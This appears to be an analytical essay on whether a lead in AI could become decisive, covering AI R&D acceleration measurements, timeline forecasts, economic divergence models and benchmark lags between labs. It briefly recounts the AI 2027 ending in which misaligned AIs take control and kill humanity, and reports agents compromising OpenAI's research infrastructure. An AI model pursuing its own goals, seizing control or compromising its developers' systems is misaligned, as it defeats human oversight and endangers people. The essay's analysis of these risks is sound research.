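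The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing because China is close behind, its AI turns out to have goals of its own, and the AIs take control and kill humanity. In the other, OpenBrain slows down to build safer systems, the United States pools its computing power to stay ahead, and a small committee ends up with enormous power. The Chinese project doesn't win in either ending. In both, a lead of months matters mainly because a longer lead increases the time the leader believes it can spend on safety work.

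A scenario is not evidence that its numbers are right, but Lifland and Kokotajlo have checked theirs. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July, with more data, they had raised the figure to about 75%.

### What AI companies have measured

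OpenAI has published the most detail about how much of its research can be done by AI. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), its November follow-up to the September report, estimates that of the tasks given to agents that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% unaided in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

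These figures show that AI is doing more of the work in the loop, and that its share is rising quickly. They don't measure r, which relates research effort to gains in efficiency. An agent could finish every task that researchers gave it while the company's models improved no faster than before, if other work was holding progress back. OpenAI also cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. The success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers started handing over easier work of the same length, and it would understate the agents' improvement if they handed over harder work.

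The averages also combine tasks with very different results. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models. By the logic of Amdahl's law, tasks of the second kind limit how much research can speed up overall. According to the September report, a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its activity figures. In November, the company said that "humans are still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

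When OpenAI researchers were asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Taken literally, the staffing answer means that 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without them, or about 1.7 times as much per person. The question was hypothetical, and people are bad at judging such trades, but a 1.7-fold gain is still far from AI replacing the workforce.

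Anthropic's figures suggest a faster pace. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, examined the company for 11 weeks between August and October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports high uncertainty, and much of its evidence can be read in more than one way. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

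Doubling the overall pace would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, estimated how much faster. Part of the pace comes from larger training runs, so algorithmic progress must have become perhaps two to three times faster. Experiments need chips, so by the square-root formula researchers must be working four to nine times faster. They have also been using up easy ideas faster for months, so the figure by now may be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12.

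The match is striking, but it isn't independent proof. Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain, and it depends on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally. Self-reports of time saved can also be much too high. If both numbers are right, they give the computing objection some support, since a tenfold speed-up of the researchers has only doubled overall progress.

Cotra's calculation also implies that AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the doubled pace, because ideas keep getting harder to find and companies can hire people only so fast. A pace that keeps climbing through 2027 will be good evidence that the loop is strong. If the pace falls back instead, the doubling was a one-off gain from automating the easiest work.

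### Forecasts after the doubling

METR's report led the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, to change its forecasts sharply. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had made only slight changes. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

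They calculated from METR's estimates that AI was making progress 1.7 times faster, five months ahead of AI 2027. In August even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Other close observers were surprised too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.)

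The group got similar dates from several methods. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing what to investigate, gave the second half of 2027, and extending staff's own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its main model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027, but adding an estimate of 1.2 for May made it later. The methods are less independent than they appear, because most rely on data from Anthropic. One of them, a simple model of Davidson's, puts superintelligence about a year away, but only if a software explosion happens at all, which is the point in dispute.

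The futurist Ramez Naam reached a very different conclusion before METR's report. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expected progress to be very rapid compared with almost any other technology but not to run away, partly because no acceleration was visible. METR's finding weakens that reason. Mowshowitz argues that people who look only at released models could still conclude that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

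Naam's later evidence is harder to dismiss. In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how long a task AI can do with an 80% success rate. AI 2027 had predicted a length more than 100 times what either company observed. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models of September, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messy, so a loop that looks strong on benchmarks may be much weaker in practice. METR's evidence has the same weakness, since much of it concerns tasks with clear answers.

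One possible reply, which Naam himself considers, is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That would reconcile the two sets of data. Direct measurement could show whether Anthropic has such a lead, but Naam complains that the company's redactions keep outsiders from settling the question.

A competitor's prospects depend on whether its own research speeds up too. Suppose a rival is three months behind when the leader's pace doubles. Over the next three months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in six, so the gap in capability widens. But if the rival's own AI reaches the same level three months later and has the same effect, the rival's pace doubles too, and it is still three months behind. The time lead grows only if the rival lacks the chips, staff or secret methods to repeat what the leader did.

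Theft and safety problems can also shorten a lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the weights. In July 2026, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a main stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Some other research continued, and when the company later restricted work on its Astra model, researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models. But a complete two-week stop would shorten a three-month lead by about a sixth if the rival kept working.

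## Can one economy outgrow all the others?

A country that leads in AI could use it to build more factories, make more goods and earn more than its rivals. Tom Davidson's essay for the research organisation Forethought, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), asked whether such a country could produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norms. If so, a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through ordinary growth. Davidson called the essay speculative and set aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

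### Growth that feeds on itself

American output is about eight times British output, and that ratio would stay the same if both economies grew exponentially at the same rate. Davidson expects the ratio to change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend part of its output on building more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend on building still more. The growth rate would rise as the economy got larger, which economists call superexponential growth.

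Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. Published forecasts vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists scenarios ranging from an extra 0.12% a year, based on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to Aschenbrenner's 30% a year or more.

If growth does accelerate, the ratio between two economies can grow enormously while the time lead stays fixed, as in the race between AI projects. Suppose one economy is 50% larger than another and both grow at 3% a year, so the smaller one is about 14 years behind. If both later speed up until output doubles every two years, and the lag is still 14 years, the larger economy will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times the size of the smaller.

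An economy has to grow a great deal before it produces nearly all of the world's output. In the equation behind Davidson's charts, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output. An economy that starts with 60% of world output would then have to grow almost 200-fold before its share passed 99%, and one that starts with 51% would have to grow about 2,400-fold. If growth ran into physical limits before then, the others would keep more than 1% of world output and would eventually catch up.

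### Why the leader needs more than half

Countries that trade with one another grow together, so the comparison should be between trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

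He thinks AI could get the United States there. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio of its output to theirs would go from 1:3 to 8:3, and the American share would be a little over 70%. The same calculation gives China two thirds. But Britain started with a tiny share and took four centuries to reach 8%, so its rise is weak evidence that an economy already producing a quarter of the world's output could grow eightfold relative to the rest. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which put a whole group of industrialising nations ahead of the rest of the world.

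An alliance would have an easier start than a single country. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce slightly more than half of the world's output, according to Davidson's figures.

Breaking off trade would be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that advanced chip factories depend on, and an American replacement would take a long time to develop. Davidson supposes that a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader's share of world output would then be unchanged, and an economy that doubles every year would soon make up the loss. A gradual separation would reduce output less. But the leader could lose its majority of world output if the break hurt it more than the others.

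Members of a winning bloc might also worry that it will split again. If 51 of 100 equal partners can abandon the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country has a government that can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

### Copying, and who owns the factories

Davidson found copying the most convincing objection. A country behind the frontier can adopt technologies that others worked hard to discover, which helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century. AI methods spread the same way. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason at length, even its published graph of performance against computing power made similar systems much easier to build.

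The leader's own companies would do much of the spreading. American AI would be worth most when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. In Davidson's example, American companies compete to sell their AI to German manufacturers, and the AI teaches German workers to build advanced robots with the machines they already have. Those robots, and the next generation they build, are then in Germany. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) gives some support to this picture. In its model, growth probably accelerates once human thinking is no longer essential, and physical capital such as computers and robots becomes the bottleneck. Owners of factories that AI can run would then have something scarce to sell.

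Each sale would enrich the American seller while reducing the American share of future output. The government would have to block many profitable sales to outgrow the world, which would make its own citizens poorer for a time. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks this might happen if a small group seized power and deliberately pursued dominance, or if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

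Kokotajlo thought this was too cautious. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, he argued that reverse engineering would be too slow, as he had argued about leaks and spying in 2019. If the leader progresses 100 times faster than normal, a product that takes a foreign engineer a year to copy will be long obsolete by the time the copy is finished. Davidson replied that copying a working product is easier than inventing it, so if AI makes inventing 100 times faster, it should do the same for copying.

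Kokotajlo and Davidson had different followers in mind. Kokotajlo was thinking of people without comparable AI, and Davidson of countries that could buy American AI or use Chinese systems six months behind it. Davidson then conceded that in an explosion like the one in AI 2027, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. Copying might then well be too slow. But he expected the software explosion to slow down, after which the followers would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building up industry still took many years, they would have time to catch up.

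Kokotajlo and Davidson still disagreed about how fast factories and robots can multiply. Kokotajlo expected industry to grow while AI was still becoming more intelligent, so that a leader six months ahead would own more than half of the useful physical capital before anyone else had comparable AI. Davidson doubted that robots would be doubling every three months so soon. He also argued that companies such as ASML could refuse a bad deal, wait six months and work with the follower, and that foreign governments could tax whatever the leader built on their soil. Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligent AI could buy such a company, hack it or hire away its staff and suppliers. But he accepted that a small country with a huge economic lead would eventually have to conquer territory or expand into space to stop the rest of the world from catching up. This suggests that growth alone would give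 the leader a temporary advantage but wouldn't be enough for domination.

### Space, and a single company

Davidson's second argument concerns resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could have a vastly larger economy than any that stayed on Earth. If technology reached its limits while one country had 90% of world output, the others would gradually catch up on Earth. But if that country had claimed 90% of the solar system's resources in the meantime, its share would last. Davidson was less sure whether a country with 60% of output could take more than 90% of space. If it couldn't, expansion into space would preserve a country's dominance but not create it.

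Davidson also considered a single company. It would need a monopoly on the best AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which he puts at about $400 trillion. If it acquired $1 trillion of capital and had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that capital would double about once a year just after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later decided that he should have counted the nine months from after the software explosion, when the AI would be far better at designing robots. He then found the company's success more plausible, although he would still bet against it.

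### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

Davidson's argument depends on several forces whose relative strength nobody knows. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, models a similar contest mathematically in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance. He leaves open whether the leader could turn its wealth into political or military power.

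There are two blocs, a leader and a follower, and three main gaps between them. The technology gap x measures how good their technology is, the deployment gap z how widely they use AI, and the hardware gap h how much computing infrastructure they have. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 therefore means equality, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The gaps change as follows:

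dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

| Term | What it represents | Range of the parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx·x | Copying closes the technology gap if λx is negative; better technology improves itself if λx is positive | −0.30 to 0.50 |
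| β·min(z, h) | Using AI produces data and experience that improve it, but only if there is hardware to run it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ·x | Better technology gets more use | 0 to 1 |
| λz·z | The follower catches up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| τ·max(z − h, 0) | A shortage of hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ·y | The leader spends extra income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| λh·h | The follower catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |

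The income gap y depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, y = x + z, so a leader with twice the technology level and twice the effective workforce has four times the income. If investment responds slowly, the same income gap takes longer to appear, but the follower still falls further behind when the gaps in technology and deployment are widening by themselves.

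### Two routes to divergence

The gaps widen without limit if λx is above 0, because a lead in technology then compounds. For two blocs that follow the same growth law, this requires that the AI research loop has an r above 1 and outpaces copying. Sytsma assumes that deployment and hardware leads fade on their own, so a positive λx is enough for divergence for any values of the other parameters within his ranges.

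If λx is negative, divergence is still possible. With plentiful hardware, the condition is

βρ > λx·λz.

In the loop on the left, which Sytsma calls a "development flywheel", more use improves the technology and better technology attracts more use. This loop can make a lead permanent without any intelligence explosion. The two forces on the right help the follower catch up.

When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through the leader's income. Higher income pays for more data centres, which let the leader use more AI, which improves its technology and raises its income again. If investment responds quickly, this loop wins when

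βμ > λx(λh + μ).

A shortage of chips therefore slows the leader but can also protect it, because the follower can't afford to build as many data centres.

Outcomes differ greatly between two of Sytsma's examples. Both blocs learn a great deal from using AI in the flywheel case, but in the "scaling wall" case they learn little and leads fade quickly. The doubling and halving times follow from his equations.

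| | Development flywheel | Scaling wall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| βρ | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 |
| λx·λz | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 |
| Log gap if hardware is plentiful | Doubles every year | Halves in 3.9 years |
| βμ | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 |
| λx(λh + μ) | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06 |
| Log gap if hardware is scarce | Doubles every 4.5 years | Halves in 3.1 years |

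Doubling the logarithm of a ratio squares the ratio, so these gaps quickly become extreme. In the flywheel case with plentiful hardware, a leader that is 10% richer than the follower becomes twice as rich in under three years and 100 times as rich in about five and a half. With scarce hardware, going from twice as rich to 100 times as rich takes about 25 years. Both cases count as divergence, but only the one with plentiful hardware resembles a sudden victory.

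### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges above. He ran 4,000 simulations, covering four lengths of head start and both fast and slow investment. The gaps converged in 20–24% of the runs, whatever the head start. The next table shows the share of runs in which the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years.

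| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The remaining runs, a little over a quarter of the total, diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap. Sytsma counts these as decisive economic advantages too, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 1.3 times as rich as the follower.

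Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had self-improving technology. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the others, and the flywheel alone drove only two, because hardware shortages usually limited the growth of deployment. According to Sytsma's plain-language summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-improving technology and 14.5 years without it, although the fastest runs took three years. In most of these runs, rivals would therefore have years to respond.

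### Interventions by the follower

Sytsma next asked whether the follower could still avoid a 100-fold gap after the leader had become five times as rich. He repeated the runs that had ended in such a gap, but changed some parameters once the leader reached that fivefold lead. "Full-stack denial" stands for measures such as chip controls and supply restrictions, which slow both the leader's research and its hardware expansion. "Ecosystem containment" stands for measures that keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

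| Measure | 100-fold gap avoided, with self-improving technology | 100-fold gap avoided, without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-improving technology and 6.9 years without. Starting earlier helped more in an intelligence explosion, where strong denial could prevent about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force. The runs without an explosion fit this conclusion less well. In those runs, strong denial worked about equally well from several early starting points, and at the fivefold point it prevented three times as many 100-fold gaps as weak denial. These results also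 come from only about 80 runs.

The interventions do poorly against an explosion partly because of the sizes Sytsma chose for them. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, and he drew the positive values of λx evenly between 0 and 0.50, so it could turn only about 12% of them negative. A follower would have better prospects if it could do much more damage to the leader's research, and worse prospects if it couldn't impose the controls at all.

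### How far to trust the percentages

These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose and are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws are positive, which means they assume self-improving technology, and the model is built so that economies always diverge in that case. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them, or 78%, reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500, or about 5%, did. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but thinks there is a 20% chance that λx is positive should expect a 100-fold gap about 20% of the time instead of 51%.

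Sytsma's assumptions also favor the flywheel. He found no data on β or ρ and let each range from 0 to 1, while the forces of catch-up are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. As a result, the flywheel condition holds in about 86% of the draws with a negative λx. Few of these runs reached 100-fold, mostly because of the limits on hardware.

An average two-year head start gives the leader 2.7 times the follower's technology and 2.7 times its deployment before any feedback begins. With fast investment, that makes the leader more than seven times as rich as the follower, which is past the point where the follower begins to intervene.

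The top value of λx also has a weak basis. Sytsma started with Eth and Davidson's finding that software efficiency doubles about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. He supposed that AI makes this four times faster, that half of the gain matters for technology in general and that a quarter of that half survives copying. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.5. But this number is already the speed at which the gap widens, and the equation multiplies λx by the gap to get that speed. Once the leader's technology is more than 2.7 times as good, the gap in the equation therefore grows faster than the calculation justifies.

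Catch-up, by contrast, closes the same percentage of the gap each year whether the leader is twice or 50 times as advanced, although a follower that is far behind has much more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that stronger catch-up at large gaps would make divergence less common and would turn unlimited gaps into very large but finite ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the follower differently, starting it six months behind and letting it advance through both its own research and diffusion. Diffusion determines how long the follower takes to catch up.

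To go from equality to a 100-fold gap in 20 years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for the whole period. An earlier growth model, in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), compared economies with autonomous AI agents to economies that used AI only as a tool. It produced growth advantages of 25 points or more by 2045 only where agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce. A lead that large would be harder to gain over a follower with agents of its own.

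Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour. If people remain necessary for part of the work, extra AI adds less to output, which slows divergence but may not prevent it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls growth models' predictions for output after AGI "radically assumption-sensitive". Sytsma's simulations also leave out war and loss of control over the AI, either of which could end the contest long before year 20.

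The restriction to two blocs leaves out the trade that was so important to Davidson's argument. A third country could sell chips to the follower, license the leader's technology to it or join it in a larger market. The follower could also overtake the leader. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulated the American and Chinese economies and found that the United States kept a stable lead while AI assisted human workers. Once AI produced goods and services independently, the number and ability of AI agents mattered more, and China could narrow the gap or, under some conditions, overtake the United States.

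## Are the leaders in AI pulling away today?

If being ahead already helps the leaders get further ahead, comparisons of AI models should show the gaps growing. As of late 2026, the leading American companies are weeks to a few months apart on public tests. The best Chinese models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are roughly three to seven months behind the leaders. Neither gap has grown steadily over the past two years, but these tests cover only models that the companies have released.

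### How to measure a lead in months

Developers drop benchmarks that have become too easy, so raw scores are hard to compare across years. Epoch AI addresses this by combining dozens of benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 on it in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. The gap in capability is the difference between two models' scores, and the time lead is the time since the leaders first reached the follower's score.

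Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured time leads with a similar scale, Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached its score to when its weights were released. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. The lag grows each day until a better open model is released, so measuring it only on release day understates how far behind open models are. By 3 December, no open model had done better and the lag was 93 days.

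The leaders' scores rise in steps, so a small difference in a trailing model's score can change its measured lag a lot. In April 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.1, which scored 149.94 on Epoch's index. GPT-5 had scored 150.00 eight months earlier, so GLM-5.1 was eight months behind. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have passed GPT-5 and been compared with a later model such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was less than five months old. Epoch's uncertainty range for GLM-5.1 is almost ten points wide, so a single lag figure can easily be off by months.

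### The companies at the top

These were the best scores of seven developers among the public models in Epoch's table in spring 2026:

| Developer | Model | Release | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 |
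| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | April 2026 | 150.2 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 |

Google and OpenAI kept overtaking each other all winter. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 edged past it three weeks later with 153.7. Google retook the lead in February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro beat it two weeks later. Anthropic was about two months behind, since its April model was still slightly below Google's February one. Meta was also about two months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both reached its level in early February.

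The differences among these four companies are smaller than the uncertainty in their scores, so their order means little. Anthropic was about third in spring, but by 3 December, according to Raschka, its Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with a score of 368. The two indexes are not identical, but this change does not support the idea that early leads are permanent.

### China and open weights

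Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the report's figure for that gap as 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The two findings are compatible, since a small difference in scores can still take months to make up.

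Developers' own comparisons are a weaker guide. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Moonshot chose the benchmarks that show this apparent near parity, and by Raschka's method Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release.

The gap between open and closed models overlaps with the gap between China and the United States, because most of the best open models are now Chinese. But Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, about three months further behind than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, so money alone doesn't put a company near the frontier.

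In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models behind the best closed models at three months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found a four-month lag for the period from January 2026 and a rise in the capability gap from about seven points to eight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the capability gap at five points by 1 September. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another Artificial Analysis index, shows the lag peaking at almost ten months in late 2024.

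| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag at release | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | Raschka |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Mid-2026 | 3.4 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Mid-2026 | 95 days | Raschka |
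| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days | Raschka |

It is hard to see a trend in these lags. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 came out a month apart but have very different lags, partly because only R1 was trained to reason at length and partly because the two sources use different indexes. Starting the series with V3 would suggest that open models are catching up quickly, while starting it with Llama would suggest that little has changed.

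The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking skills. That lag is more relevant to domination than an average over school-style exams.

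Mozilla also fitted trends to METR's data on how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, models can complete with a 50% success rate. Open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The closed models' task length had been doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long. The open models' task length had been doubling every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued. But the trends were fitted to so few models that the difference in growth rates could easily be noise.

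### The same discovery twice

Benchmarks cover released models, but discoveries made by unreleased models hint at what AI companies have internally. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI twice announced similar discoveries at almost the same time.

The first concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables can be made true. Trying every combination of values takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the steps needed by any method would grow at least as fast as 2^(cn), for some constant c above zero. On 26 October, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic published its own refutation a day later, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input,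 using 14 million tokens of output, or very roughly ten million words.

Anthropic had its result ten days before OpenAI announced anything, and it describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. The one-day gap between the announcements is weak evidence of who was ahead, since a company that hears of a rival's result has a reason to publish its own at once. But if either company had been a year ahead of the other, it would probably have solved the problem long before October.

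Then, on 5 December, the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models in recent months, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. The dates would have been the best measure of the lead. It is also unclear whether both found the same weaknesses. Even so, neither company was the only one able to find such flaws for long, which matters because secret code-breaking could be very valuable to a state.

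Labs that make similar discoveries at about the same time don't always have similar abilities. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the effort began on 1 September, when OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. They put about 10,000 agents to work on the remaining ones, at a cost of millions of dollars, and had the proof a week later. Sam Altman said that the rumours were about Anthropic's models and that "we were curious if ours could do it too".

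Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on a closely related problem with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before they could publish. Altman replied that the two approaches appear to be different. Whoever is right about the method, OpenAI learned where to spend its computing power just from knowing that a problem was within reach. A secret result can therefore lose much of its head start even if nobody leaks any of the proof.

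### What closes a gap

Followers benefit from falling costs. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a follower three months behind pays about half of what the leader paid for the same performance, and one six months behind pays a little over a quarter. The estimate excludes training costs, and the leader's running costs fall too. Falling costs therefore make it easier for followers to match the leader's earlier performance, but not to catch up with its current performance.

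Followers have also needed much less computation to train their models. By Epoch's estimates, training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, about an eleventh as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations but scored 147.4. Epoch marks its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change this conclusion.

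Published methods explain part of this, and researchers who change employers bring knowledge of unpublished ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, mentions the "Mistral exodus" of 2023, when researchers left Meta's AI laboratory and started the French company Mistral. Researchers who leave may not take any files, but they still know which ideas worked and, often more usefully, which expensive ones failed.

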